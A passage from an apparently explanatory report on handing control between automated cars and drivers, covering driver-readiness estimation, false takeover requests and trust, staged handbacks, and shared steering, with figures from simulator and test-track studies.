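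5. It issues a warning if the probability of a good state is too low, and goes into an emergency mode if the driver does not respond and conditions become too dangerous.

Bayes' rule in the third step says that

probability of a state after the reading ∝ forecast probability × probability of that reading in that state

Suppose a driver is always either attentive or distracted, with a 95 per cent chance of staying in the same state from one half-second to the next. An attentive driver looks at the road in 80 per cent of readings and a distracted one in 20 per cent. The car's initial estimate is a 90 per cent chance that the driver is attentive. These figures are invented for illustration.

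| Reading | Forecast that the driver is attentive | Estimate after the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the road | 86% | 61% |
| Away from the road | 60% | 27% |
| Away from the road | 29% | 9% |
| On the road | 13% | 38% |
| Away from the road | 39% | 14% |

The readings roughly follow the first 3 seconds of the San Antonio record. One look at the road raises the estimate from 9 to 38 per cent, still below the 50 per cent threshold that Ríos Insua and colleagues call natural. Ford's timer would have returned to zero at the same moment. Ríos Insua and colleagues also describe a second alarm, which works out the most likely sequence of past states and goes off if too many of them were bad. This is close to the accumulated-distraction warning that the NTSB wants.

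The result depends on the assumed probabilities. If drivers had only a 70 per cent chance of staying in the same state, the same glance would raise the estimate to 68 per cent, and the car would treat the driver as attentive. Designers therefore have to estimate these probabilities from data on real drivers.

This pipeline estimates the probability that the driver is in a good state. To predict takeover time from that, a designer needs another model that links driver states and scenes to measured takeover times. Zhang and colleagues' regression could be a starting point. A car could use it to lengthen the expected time when the camera detects a phone in the driver's hand, but the regression predicts only group averages.

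### Checking the prediction

Ríos Insua and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, which can show that the calculations give sensible results but not that they identify distracted people. A proper test needs real takeovers by drivers who weren't in the model's training data. In the Delft experiment, 57 people each took over nine times. If researchers set aside a random tenth of the takeovers for testing, the model will usually have trained on other takeovers by the same people, and may do well because it has learned their habits. Researchers should set aside all the takeovers by some of the drivers, because a new car has to work for an owner it has no data on.

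The prediction should also be more accurate than a simple baseline, such as using the average takeover time for every driver, and it should use only data the car has when it issues the request. That rules out the Delft drivers' ratings of their spare capacity, which they gave after taking over.

The main difficulty is that nobody can observe readiness until a takeover happens, and better sensors would not change that. Researchers train a model on sensor readings paired with the right answer, called the label. Here the label is usually the takeover time, which depends on urgency as well as readiness. In Gold and colleagues' study, drivers responded sooner with a 5-second budget than with a 7-second one. A model trained on those times without the budget would rate the hurried drivers as more ready, even though they checked their mirrors less. Including the budget as an input helps, but urgency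 also depends on how dangerous the scene looks to the driver, which the car can only estimate.

Each takeover also gives only one measurement. The same driver might have taken a second longer if the request had come mid-sentence. Two drivers with identical readings can therefore have quite different labels, and even a perfect model could not predict the difference.

Missing labels are another problem, because drivers who never respond have no takeover time, and if researchers drop them, the model learns only from drivers who responded. It is better to record the missing times as "longer than 10 seconds" and use survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that can handle events that had not happened when observation ended. Data from cars on the road may also be biased. Ford's monitoring module stores detailed gaze data only if the airbag module is triggered, the driver brakes suddenly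 or the car brakes automatically. A driver who calmly steers round a stopped car leaves no such record, so a model trained on these files would have few examples of good takeovers.

### Differences between drivers

A model also needs to allow for lasting differences between people, some of which cameras cannot detect. Binghamton University's *History of head injury could affect your ability to use self-driving vehicles* (2026) describes a simulator study of ice-hockey players with a history of concussions or repeated blows to the head. The players managed 81 per cent of the takeovers the simulated Level 3 car requested, against 93 per cent for people of about the same age who did not play high-contact sports. They were also slower to take over, kept successful control for less time, and had more trouble answering questions about what would happen next on the road.

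Each group had 17 people, and the players were professionals, according to the Austrian news site krone.at. If two of the 17 players had failed every takeover and the rest had matched the comparison group, the gap would still be about 12 percentage points. Hockey players may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to head injury. The study justifies testing more people, but not telling former players to avoid Level 3 cars.

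The players did no worse than the others on the cognitive tests and did not report more mental strain. If the difference is real, a short test at the dealership or a question about how the driver feels might miss it. A car could instead learn from its owner's takeovers, but at Level 3 these may be too rare to reveal much before an urgent one happens. A car could also ask about medical history, but owners might reasonably refuse to answer, and the answer would reveal little about any one person.

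Age and temperament are poor guides to readiness. Experiments disagree on whether older drivers take longer to take over, and the evidence on temperament is mostly about how people drive under pressure. Liang and colleagues note that drivers who are sensitive to risk are especially likely to overreact when the time budget is tight. A quick response could therefore make such a driver look readier than they are.

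### When the driver is not ready

What the car should do about an unready driver depends on how much time it has. If it has known about a motorway exit for an hour, it can prompt the driver early, ask them to put the phone away, and delay the handback until they have watched the road for a while. It can also slow down, which lengthens the time budget. Prompting may not be enough, because a driver who looks up at an alert may still not understand what is happening on the road. The San Antonio driver got his second alert 8 seconds before the crash and was looking at the screen again within about 3 seconds.

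If a crash scene appears 7 seconds ahead, the car has to start its own fallback while it is still asking the driver to take over. Halin and colleagues cite a proposal by Herzberger and colleagues for a diagnostic takeover request, in which the driver's first response helps predict whether the takeover will be risky. A car that detected no movement within a second or two could begin braking without waiting for the 7 seconds to run out. The proposal is still theoretical.

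Halin and colleagues also suggest a rule for when to stop. They score the driver and the car from 0 to 1 on how much of the driving each could do, call the missing part of each score a deficit, and calculate

shortfall = driver's deficit + car's deficit − 1

If the driver scores 0.3 and the car 0.8, the deficits are 0.7 and 0.2 and the shortfall is −0.1, so together they can just manage. If heavy rain cuts the car's score to 0.5, the shortfall becomes +0.2 and the car should make a safety stop. Halin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule assumes perfect cooperation and a fixed level of road difficulty. It works badly for a complete handback, because the car's score falls to 0 and the driver would need a perfect score to avoid a shortfall, which few people driving by hand would get.

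A Level 2 car has fewer options, because it relies on the driver to notice what it has missed. Switching off would hand control to a driver the car has just judged unready, so Ford's approach of continuing to steer while slowing down is more sensible. But a car doing 10 km/h on a motorway is a hazard, particularly if the monitor was wrong and the driver was attentive. How sure the car needs to be that the driver is unready before it stops should therefore depend on where it can stop. It can act on modest doubts if there is a clear hard shoulder beside it, but in the middle lane at night it should first try harder to rouse the driver.

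## What do false and unnecessary takeover requests do to trust and compliance?

A car issues takeover requests using imperfect sensor data, so some of them are wrong. A false request is issued when there is no real problem, for instance when the software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. An unnecessary request concerns a real problem that the car could have handled, such as roadworks it would have passed safely. A silent failure occurs when the driver needs to take over but the car issues no request.

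Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false from unnecessary collision warnings slightly differently. They define a false alarm as a random activation that the driver cannot interpret, and an unnecessary alarm as one where the algorithm classifies a situation as hazardous but the driver does not. This distinction works for someone who is driving and can see that the vehicle ahead is about to turn off. After a takeover, nobody can observe what the car would have done, so the driver may never learn that a request was unnecessary.

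### Why most requests may be false

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence, describes how missed and false requests are related. Suppose the car combines its evidence into a single danger score and issues a request whenever the score passes a threshold. Moments that need a person tend to score higher than moments that don't, but the scores overlap. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more of the real problems but also produces more false requests, and raising it reduces both.

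Even a good system will issue mostly false requests if real problems are rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made this argument about collision warnings. To see how it works, suppose that 1 moment in 100 needs a person, and that the car catches 99 per cent of these moments but wrongly issues a request in 5 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 moments, 100 need a person and 99 of them lead to a request. The other 9,900 lead to 495 requests. Only 99 of the 594 requests are real, or 1 in 6. In general,

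share of requests that are real = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of moments that need a person, h is the share of those that the car catches, and f is the share of the other moments in which it wrongly issues a request.

The next table shows what happens if the designer raises the threshold without improving the sensors. It assumes that the scores for the two kinds of moment follow bell curves of equal width, with centres about 4 standard deviations apart. This distance is called d′, and a larger d′ means a better detector.

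| Wrong requests, as a share of moments that need nobody | Real problems caught, out of 100 | False requests | Share of requests that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 495 | 17% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 10 | 89% |

At the strictest setting, drivers can believe nearly every request, but the system gives no warning for 19 in 100 real problems. If only 1 moment in 10,000 needed a person, which may be closer to motorway driving, about 1 request in 500 would be real at the loosest setting. Parasuraman and colleagues noted that drivers dislike false warnings, and expected that alarms could be less effective when real problems are rare.

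The timing of a request also works like a threshold. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones explains that an earlier alert gives the driver a better chance of avoiding a hazard but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensors may be wrong or the hazard may clear before the car arrives. Huang and Pitts feared that drivers would take early requests for false alarms, and if Jones is right, some of those drivers would be correct.

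### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is no alert. A driver complies by taking the wheel when a takeover request sounds, and relies on the system by continuing to read because no request has sounded.

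Ideally, drivers' compliance would depend on how often requests are real, and their reliance would depend on how often silence means that no takeover is needed. At the loosest threshold in the table, 1 request in 6 is real, but silence correctly means that no takeover is needed 9,405 times in 9,406. A driver who judged requests and silence separately would doubt the requests but keep reading calmly between them.

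Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while monitoring a gauge for faults. Detecting a fault took mental arithmetic, because the gauge's safe range changed every 30 seconds. Half of the 80 trials contained a fault. One group had no aid, and a second had an aid that sounded an alarm for every fault and gave no false alarms. A third group's aid caught all 40 faults but also gave 32 false alarms. A fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The researchers told participants in advance which kind of error to expect.

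| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to a fault when the aid caught it | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreed with a true alarm | | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with a correct silence | | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Overall detection of faults (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Misses reduced reliance but not compliance. People whose aid missed faults responded to its alarms as quickly as people with a perfect aid, but they kept checking the gauge and steered the target less accurately. Their tracking error averaged 182, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with no aid or a perfect one.

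False alarms reduced compliance sharply. People still agreed with 93 per cent of the true alarms, but took about four times as long, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They rejected about two-thirds of the false alarms. They also detected faults less well than people who had no aid.

False alarms seem to have reduced reliance too. The false-alarm group's tracking error, measured before any alarm sounded, averaged 243. Its tracking was also worse than with the perfect aid on trials where the alarm never sounded, even though silence always meant that the gauge was fine. Dixon and colleagues suggest that frequent alarms are disruptive, and that people notice false alarms more than misses and come to distrust the whole system. False alarms damaged fault detection more than misses did, but the difference in tracking between the two groups was not statistically significant.

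The experiment's design may partly explain why false alarms also affected reliance. The aid with false alarms sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so people who expected an alarm almost every half-minute had good reason to look at the gauge early. A Level 3 driver might get one request in an hour and would have much less reason to look up between requests. Later experiments have had mixed results on whether misses also reduce compliance, so it is safer to say that each kind of error mainly affects one response than that compliance and reliance are independent.

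### Do people stop responding to alarms that are usually false?

People in control rooms and cockpits call the loss of compliance the cry-wolf effect, and air traffic controllers should be prone to it. Their screens show a conflict alert when the computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of these alerts were nuisances in American centres handling aircraft en route, and 44 per cent in those handling traffic around airports. They based the estimate partly on whether and when controllers responded, so it can't show whether controllers wrongly ignored real alerts.

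*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar tracks to classify 497 alerts independently of the controllers' opinions, and found that 47 per cent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones, respond late or let aircraft get too close. Often they had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

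This last finding probably explains most of the difference from the laboratory. Controllers watch the traffic all the time, so a conflict alert mainly confirms something they have already seen, and they can quickly tell whether it is true. Dixon and colleagues' students had to do a sum to check each alarm. Many false conflict alerts probably also make sense to controllers, who may regard them as reasonable caution because, unlike random alarms, they involve two real aircraft whose paths seemed to converge.

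The radar data come from a comparison between facilities, which may also differ in traffic, staffing and training, so they don't prove that false alerts are harmless. They also don't cover extreme cases. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a system in West African upper airspace that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them to be false. The two real alerts are too few to measure whether controllers had become slower to respond to real ones.

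A driver who is reading resembles the student more than the controller, because he isn't watching the traffic when the request comes. But he can check many requests by looking up, which is much quicker than doing arithmetic. If false requests weaken his compliance, he will most likely look at the road and wait to take over until he sees a reason to. That delay would do the most harm when the hazard is hard to see, such as a failing sensor or a lane closure beyond a bend.

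### False requests on the road and in the simulator

Drivers comply with their first false request. TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) describes a test-track experiment with 36 people, some of whom were doing a visually demanding task on a tablet while the others only monitored the car. After several uneventful laps, the car issued a request for no reason, and both groups took over successfully. When the car instead failed to issue a request in a critical situation, 58 to 89 per cent of takeovers by people doing the task were unsuccessful, depending on the situation, compared with 24 to 61 per cent for those only monitoring. Drivers who have never had a false request have no reason to doubt the next request, so this experiment could not show whether false requests make drivers less likely to comply with later ones (the cry-wolf effect).

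Later requests, and what drivers say about them, are more informative than the first. Even justified requests can reduce trust at first. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, cite work by Hergeth and colleagues in which the first takeover request strongly reduced drivers' trust, which then rose between the first request and the eighth. A fair test of false requests therefore has to compare them with real ones, not with a drive without requests.

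In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022) compared justified takeover requests, false requests and missed hazards with 59 students in a desktop simulator. Each student drove through eight events while playing Tetris and rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. One group received eight justified requests. For a second group, the second, third, fifth and sixth requests were false. For a third group, the car missed the hazards at those points.

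| Group | Mean trust rating (0–10) |
|---|---|
| All requests justified | 7.97 |
| Four of the eight requests false | 7.70 |
| Four hazards missed | 5.60 |

Only the misses reduced trust significantly. The researchers had told drivers that false requests or misses might occur, which may have weakened the effect on trust. The experiment also could not measure compliance, because the automation switched itself off at every request and the car made an emergency stop if the driver didn't respond.

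Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, studied trust and the next takeover in 60 drivers new to automated driving. Each 18-minute simulator drive had 15 road events, and the car dealt correctly with 93, 80 or 60 per cent of them. At the lower levels of reliability, trust was higher with false requests than with misses. Drivers were about 0.41 seconds slower in the takeover after a miss and about 0.14 seconds faster in the one after a false request, though the second difference could easily be due to chance.

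Drivers may benefit slightly from a false request because it gives them practice. Across the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. However, drivers in a laboratory may get too few false requests to learn to doubt them. At 60 per cent reliability, only about six of Chen and Liu's 15 events were errors, whereas Dixon and colleagues' students had 32 false alarms in under an hour.

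The trust ratings also don't measure what matters for safety, which is whether drivers act on the next request. A driver may see a car that issues needless requests as cautious, and so trust it not to crash, while taking its next request less seriously. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, argues that false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust. If so, the high ratings are reassuring, but ratings and behaviour can differ. In Ayoub and Avetisyan's 2021 experiment, 42 students watched videos of automated cars that sometimes crashed, and were asked partway through each one whether they would take over. Their trust ratings quickly followed the car's accuracy, which was 95, 80 or 70 per cent, but their choices still depended on whether the first ten videos had shown only successes or only failures.

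Gaze is a better indicator of reliance than trust ratings are. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) reports an experiment in which 49 people rode round a test track in a car they believed was driving itself, while a safety driver in the passenger seat secretly controlled it with a joystick. Partway through, some got a takeover request with no apparent cause, and others got one with a "sensor malfunction" message. Trust fell overall, but no more in one group than in the other. After the unfounded request, people spent about 44 per cent of their time watching the traffic and the car's controls, up from 35 per cent, and the explained request had much the same effect. The extra monitoring therefore seems to be a reaction to any interruption, not specifically to a false request.

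A few minutes after the earlier request, the car drifted into the oncoming lane without issuing a request, and nobody took over safely and in time. Six people took over slightly late and just kept the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 took over too late or did not react. Every group had received an earlier request before the drift, so we can't tell whether that request made any difference. Nearly all the evidence from cars comes from drivers observed for only one or two sessions. An owner who has had a needless request at the same bridge every morning for a year may behave quite differently, but researchers have not yet followed such owners.

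### What might make requests easier to believe

A designer can use two thresholds instead of one. In the worked example, the strictest threshold would produce 91 urgent requests, of which 81 were real. The other 503 moments that pass the loosest threshold would produce a milder caution, which would be right only about 1 time in 28. Grading the alerts this way keeps the urgent request believable, but 18 of the 100 real problems would lead only to a caution that drivers have good reason to ignore. It makes sense for that caution to ask for a glance at the road, not a takeover. Ríos Insua and colleagues follow the same principle with their standard and critical warnings, but they tried them only in simulation, which cannot show whether drivers would stop heeding the weaker one.

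In a simulator study with 23 people, *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* found that drivers preferred advance notice and spoken explanations to a bare request. Preference is weak evidence about behaviour, however, and the DEKRA experiment found no clear benefit for trust or gaze from the "sensor malfunction" message. Drivers could not check that message by looking out of the window. A reason such as "lane closed ahead" might help more, because drivers can see whether it is true. Over time, they might learn that the car is reliable about lane closures but poor at recognising shadows, and doubt only the less reliable requests.

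A takeover request can also show the driver part of the hazard scene instead of only describing it. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) compared eight designs with a plain baseline in an online study of 225 people. Subjective ratings were higher with the added information, but abstract information did not improve people's measured awareness of the situation. Weaver and DeLucia's meta-analysis likewise found no benefit from giving drivers extra information during a takeover. Colley and colleagues' participants were watching a monitor at home, and a live camera image of the actual obstacle might work better than symbols, although a driver studying that image is not yet looking at the road.

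The remaining option is to let the driver decline. This would make unnecessary requests much less disruptive, because the driver could glance up, see that the car was handling the situation and go back to reading. It is only safe if the car can keep driving while the driver decides and can stop by itself if the request was necessary. A car that switches off as it issues the request, as in the 2022 simulator experiment, gives the driver no choice. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) models the decisions people make when a car suggests that they take over, which is a better starting point for designing such a system than experiments in which they must.

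Frequent unnecessary requests can get drivers into the habit of declining without looking. If only 1 request in 6 is real, a driver who declines them all is right five times out of six, and each harmless refusal makes the next one easier. People may develop the opposite habit with AI agents that ask permission for every step, and approve everything unread. A car could be designed to accept a refusal only after its camera has detected the driver looking at the road for a few seconds, although looking does not guarantee understanding. To test the idea, researchers would have to mix real and unnecessary requests over many drives and count how many of the real ones drivers declined.

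## How can control be handed back in stages?

A car hands back control in stages when it first prompts its driver to glance at the road and only later signals for a takeover. A handback can have up to six stages, each meant to address a different problem with handing everything over at once.

| Stage | What happens | Cost it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice | the car announces a handback well ahead, for instance before a motorway exit | hurry and surprise |
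| Monitoring request | the car keeps driving but asks the driver to watch the road | taking over without knowing the traffic |
| Takeover request | the car asks the driver to resume control | delay |
| Shared control | both steer while the car's share shrinks | abrupt first inputs |
| Confirmation | the car keeps control until it detects a deliberate input | a gap in which nobody steers |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | the car stops if nobody responds | a crash after a missed request |

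The car has time for all six steps before a planned exit, but if a crash scene is 7 seconds ahead, it has time for little more than the request. Some designs use a single step. In the simulator experiment of *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), the automation switched off as soon as the driver pressed the brake, so the driver also had to start steering at that moment.

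### Asking the driver to watch first

People often have to step in at certain places, such as roadworks and junctions, so a car can use a map to issue a monitoring request before its sensors could detect a problem. In effect, the car drops from Level 3 to Level 2 for a few seconds and notifies the driver of the change.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested handing control back in stages with 41 people and analysed data from 38. The participants played games on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards zebra crossings at 50 km/h. At two out of five crossings, pedestrians stepped out from behind an obstacle. In one session the car issued a monitoring request 12 seconds before every crossing, then a takeover request 5 seconds before it if pedestrians appeared. In another session it issued only the takeover request.

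| | Monitoring request first | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | 0.38 s before the takeover request | 2.64 s after it |
| Start of braking after the takeover request | 1.86 s | 2.30 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |
| Peak deceleration | 8.42 m/s² | 8.72 m/s² |
| Rated workload (0–100) | 20.6 | 26.5 |

The difference in peak deceleration could easily be due to chance, and drivers rated the two systems about equally usable. The other differences are statistically significant. Lu and colleagues calculate that braking 0.44 seconds earlier at 8 m/s² cuts the car's speed by another 13 km/h. A driver braked needlessly at only one of 114 crossings without pedestrians, and 31 of the 38 drivers preferred the system with monitoring requests.

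Drivers who got a monitoring request also had 7 more seconds of warning, and extra time helps by itself, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of staging from the benefit of time. A single takeover request 12 seconds ahead would be a fairer comparison, but that would be too early to tell whether anyone would cross. The car would have had to hand back control at all five crossings, three times unnecessarily. A monitoring request gives drivers the same amount of warning with only a short interruption.

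In a final session, the car issued a monitoring request but no takeover request before pedestrians stepped out. Three of the 38 drivers hit them, although their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel. They said afterwards that they had been waiting for the takeover request. The rest began braking after 2.37 seconds on average, compared with 1.82 seconds at their second ordinary takeover request. With so few drivers, the true crash rate could be anywhere from 2 to 21 per cent. People still absorbed in a game would probably have done worse, so the monitoring request may have prevented some crashes, but the experiment had no such group.

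A video analysis of the same drivers points to another weakness. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, found that everyone looked up at every monitoring request, but drivers were less consistent in getting their hands and feet ready. At the third request, only three of the six drivers whose first two requests had not led to a takeover got their hands ready, compared with all three drivers who had already had two takeovers. For feet, the counts were none of four and four of four, respectively. These groups are tiny, but the pattern resembles the cry-wolf effect.

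Designers therefore face a dilemma, because drivers learn to wait for a takeover request if one follows every real hazard, but stop preparing if monitoring requests usually lead to nothing. Lu and colleagues suggest testing different ratios of the two kinds of request. Designers could also require drivers to hold the wheel while monitoring. In an earlier experiment by Gold and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues cite, drivers took over faster and missed fewer takeovers when they had to do this. However, the three drivers who hit the pedestrians were holding the wheel.

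### Handbacks the car can plan

The car can add more stages when the point where its automation will end is known long in advance. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) reports a simulator experiment in which 32 people approached a motorway exit, with either a single request or three stages (information, a warning and a command). With three stages, drivers looked up and took over sooner, trusted the system more and reported less mental workload. The gains were largest for women and for drivers who did nothing until the command, so the early messages may prepare even people who appear to ignore them. An exit is an easy test, though, because a driver who responds too late only misses the exit.

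Hasegawa, Wu and Kihara (2024) found that a two-stage procedure improved lane changes after the takeover. Drivers' gaze was busy and widely spread at first, then became stable and centred about 20 to 30 seconds after they began to prepare. If that change shows when drivers have understood the traffic, they need several times the 7 seconds that experiments commonly allow. A car at 100 km/h travels between 550 and 850 metres in 20 to 30 seconds. A stable gaze could also mean that drivers have lost interest in the mirrors, so researchers would need to ask them about the traffic to check whether they understand it.

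The choice of device seems to matter less than the warning. *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions* reports hardly any difference between devices in workload, usability or driving quality.

### Showing how sure the automation is

A car can continuously display the automation's confidence level instead of issuing requests at set moments. Lu and colleagues review several designs, including a bar of lights on the instrument panel and a strip of light that changes colour. In an experiment by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), a symbol appeared when the situation was unclear, for instance when the vehicle ahead was straddling two lanes. The car never issued a takeover request, so drivers had to decide for themselves when to step in. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol stepped in with more time left before a collision.

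Such displays suit a Level 2 driver, who is supposed to be watching the road. A Level 3 driver who wants to read may ignore the display, and checking it often would interrupt the reading. Tijerina and colleagues (2017) found that drivers came to disregard low-confidence notices that were frequent and rarely needed a response. The display is also limited to the uncertainty the car has calculated. If the car misreads a lane marking with high confidence, the display will reassure the driver when they most need a warning.

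### Fading the automation out

Shared control divides the steering during the handback itself. The simplest version blends two commands:

u = (1 − a) × u_auto + a × u_human

Here u is the steering the car applies, u_auto is the automation's command, and u_human is the driver's command. The driver's share, a, rises from 0 to 1 during the handback.

Suppose the automation is holding the steering at 3 degrees in a gentle bend, but the driver hasn't noticed the bend and is holding 0. An instant switch makes the steering jump from 3 degrees to 0. If the driver's share of control, a, instead rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 3 seconds, the steering changes by 1 degree a second. This ramp is useful only if the driver reacts during it, so suppose the driver notices the bend after 1 second and has turned to 3 degrees after 2 seconds.

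| Seconds | Driver's share, a | Driver's command | Steering after an instant switch | Steering with the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0° | 0° | 3° |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0° | 0° | 2° |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5° | 1.5° | 2.25° |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3° | 3° | 3° |
| 3 | 1 | 3° | 3° | 3° |

At 100 km/h in a car with ordinary steering, the instant switch would put the car about 1.7 metres off its line after 2 seconds, far enough to cross into the next lane. With the ramp, it would be about 0.3 metres off. If the driver never reacts, the ramp only briefly delays the drift, because after 3 seconds neither the driver nor the automation is steering round the bend.

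### Why a driver can't be set like a controller

Control engineers have long had a way to avoid such jumps between machines. Suppose an operator is holding a valve 60 per cent open by hand, and an automatic controller is about to take over. A common type of controller calculates

output = gain × present error + accumulated error

The controller sets the valve by adding two terms, one for the present error, which is the gap between the desired and actual readings, and one for the accumulated error, which it keeps in memory as a number. If the valve is at 60 per cent and the terms are 10 and 30, the valve will jump to 40 per cent when the controller takes over. To prevent this, the software changes the stored number from 30 to 50 just before the switch, so the output starts at 60 and moves gradually from there. This method, which engineers call bumpless transfer, sets the incoming controller's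 state to match the outgoing output.

A driver's state includes awareness of the traffic, a feel for the car and the force in the arms, and a designer can't set any of these directly. An ordinary steering wheel helps because it turns with the automation, so a driver who grips it in a bend already has it at the right angle. But the driver must then supply the force that the motor was supplying, and has to know that the bend continues. The car can therefore take control from a person smoothly, but it can't guarantee a smooth handback, because it can only give the driver time and information.

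### Who is in charge halfway?

Blending control creates a new risk of confusion over who is in charge. The driver may hold the wheel lightly because the car still seems to be steering, while the software treats the light grip as a sign of readiness and keeps reducing its share of the steering.

The car's response to the driver also changes from second to second. Suppose the driver in the example turns the wheel 30 degrees to avoid a motorcycle. One second into the ramp, the car applies ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 30 = 12 degrees. A second later, the same movement produces 21 degrees. A driver who turned harder because the car responded too little would then get too much steering.

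How much of the handover the driver can feel depends on the design. Wang and colleagues distinguish haptic shared control, in which the driver and a motor push on the same wheel, from input mixing, in which software combines their commands downstream of the steering wheel. With input mixing, the driver can tell what the automation is doing only from how the car moves. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares manual steering, haptic shared control and traded control during overtaking in virtual reality, and includes participants' ratings of whether they had sufficient control. Such ratings are useful but not enough, since a driver may feel fully in control while the car does half the steering.

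### Tests of shared steering and braking

In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) tested 32 drivers in a simulated car that followed another vehicle through a town. After the takeover request, the automation either switched off or kept a fixed half of the control. The vehicle ahead braked as hard as it could, either at the moment of the request or 1 second later.

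With shared control, the minimum time to collision was longer in both cases (p = 0.024 and p = 0.044). Two other safety measures, how long and how far drivers stayed below a threshold time to collision, did not improve significantly. Drivers generally braked later, perhaps because they expected the car to help.

Averages don't show all of the harm. When the vehicle ahead braked at the moment of the request, 26 drivers did better with shared control by more than 0.2 seconds, but several crashed while using it. Only one driver did worse by more than 0.2 seconds, so the others who crashed must have come about as close to a collision without it. Zhou and colleagues link poor results to mental overload and recommend training, but their evidence comes mainly from that one driver.

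A fixed half share can't show whether a ramp works. Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, compare six ways of changing the driver's share:

- a step, which switches at once
- a straight line
- an S-shaped curve, which starts and ends gently
- an equal split throughout the transition
- a curve that rises fast and then slows
- an adaptive rule, which gives the automation more control again if the car strays from its path or points the wrong way

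Some shared-control designs blend the aims of the driver and the automation instead of their steering commands, so each one's share of control determines how strongly it corrects a departure from the path. In simulated lane changes, an adaptive rule for setting the share led to smaller departures and less driver effort than conventional ramps did.

Their mathematics assumes that the driver and the automation know each other's aims. But a driver who has just put down a book does not know the planned path, and may have good reason to leave it. If the driver swerves round an obstacle that the sensors have missed, the adaptive rule would treat the swerve as an error and strengthen the automation. The controller in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020), also tried in simulation, yields when the driver steers enough to avoid an obstacle and otherwise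 steers round it, but this too works only for obstacles it has detected.

*Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) compares two ways of handing back control, with 26 people in a real automated car. One guides the driver through the steering wheel in two phases, and the other fades out the steering force. Both methods are gradual, so the comparison can't show whether either is better than an instant switch. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which continuous haptic guidance outperformed switching between supervision and manual control and reduced drivers' workload. Those drivers kept their hands on the wheel throughout, so the findings are weak evidence about drivers who have been reading.

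### Confirming the handback

The car needs some evidence that the driver meant to take control before it confirms a handback. The simulated car in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) switched to manual when the driver pressed a button, pushed the brake past 10 per cent or turned the wheel more than 7 degrees. Takeover experiments commonly count 2 degrees of steering as a deliberate input. If the threshold is low, a bump of the knee can switch the automation off, but if it is high, the car can miss a real correction. The driver in the gentle bend, who turned the wheel by 3 degrees, would have taken control under the 2-degree threshold but not the 7-degree one.

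Pilots and hospital staff confirm handovers by speaking. One pilot says "you have control" and the other answers "I have control". The reply makes the receiver acknowledge the transfer, which the crew of Air France flight 447 did not always do. Nurses and doctors often work through a fixed list covering the patient's situation, background, assessment and recommended care. A written summary from an AI agent can serve a similar purpose for the person who takes over its task.

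A car could use the method by naming the speed limit, the closed lane and the vehicle alongside, and asking the driver to answer each time. Three exchanges of 3 seconds would take 9 seconds, longer than the 7-second time budget common in experiments, so a spoken checklist suits only planned handbacks. Drivers might also learn to answer "yes" without looking, so a question such as "What is in the lane to your left?" would be better, provided the car can recognise the answer. Lu and colleagues' spoken request, "Please monitor", needed no reply, so their results don't show whether answering helps. Crews also rehearse their exchanges, which car owners are unlikely to do.

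### Handbacks managed from the road

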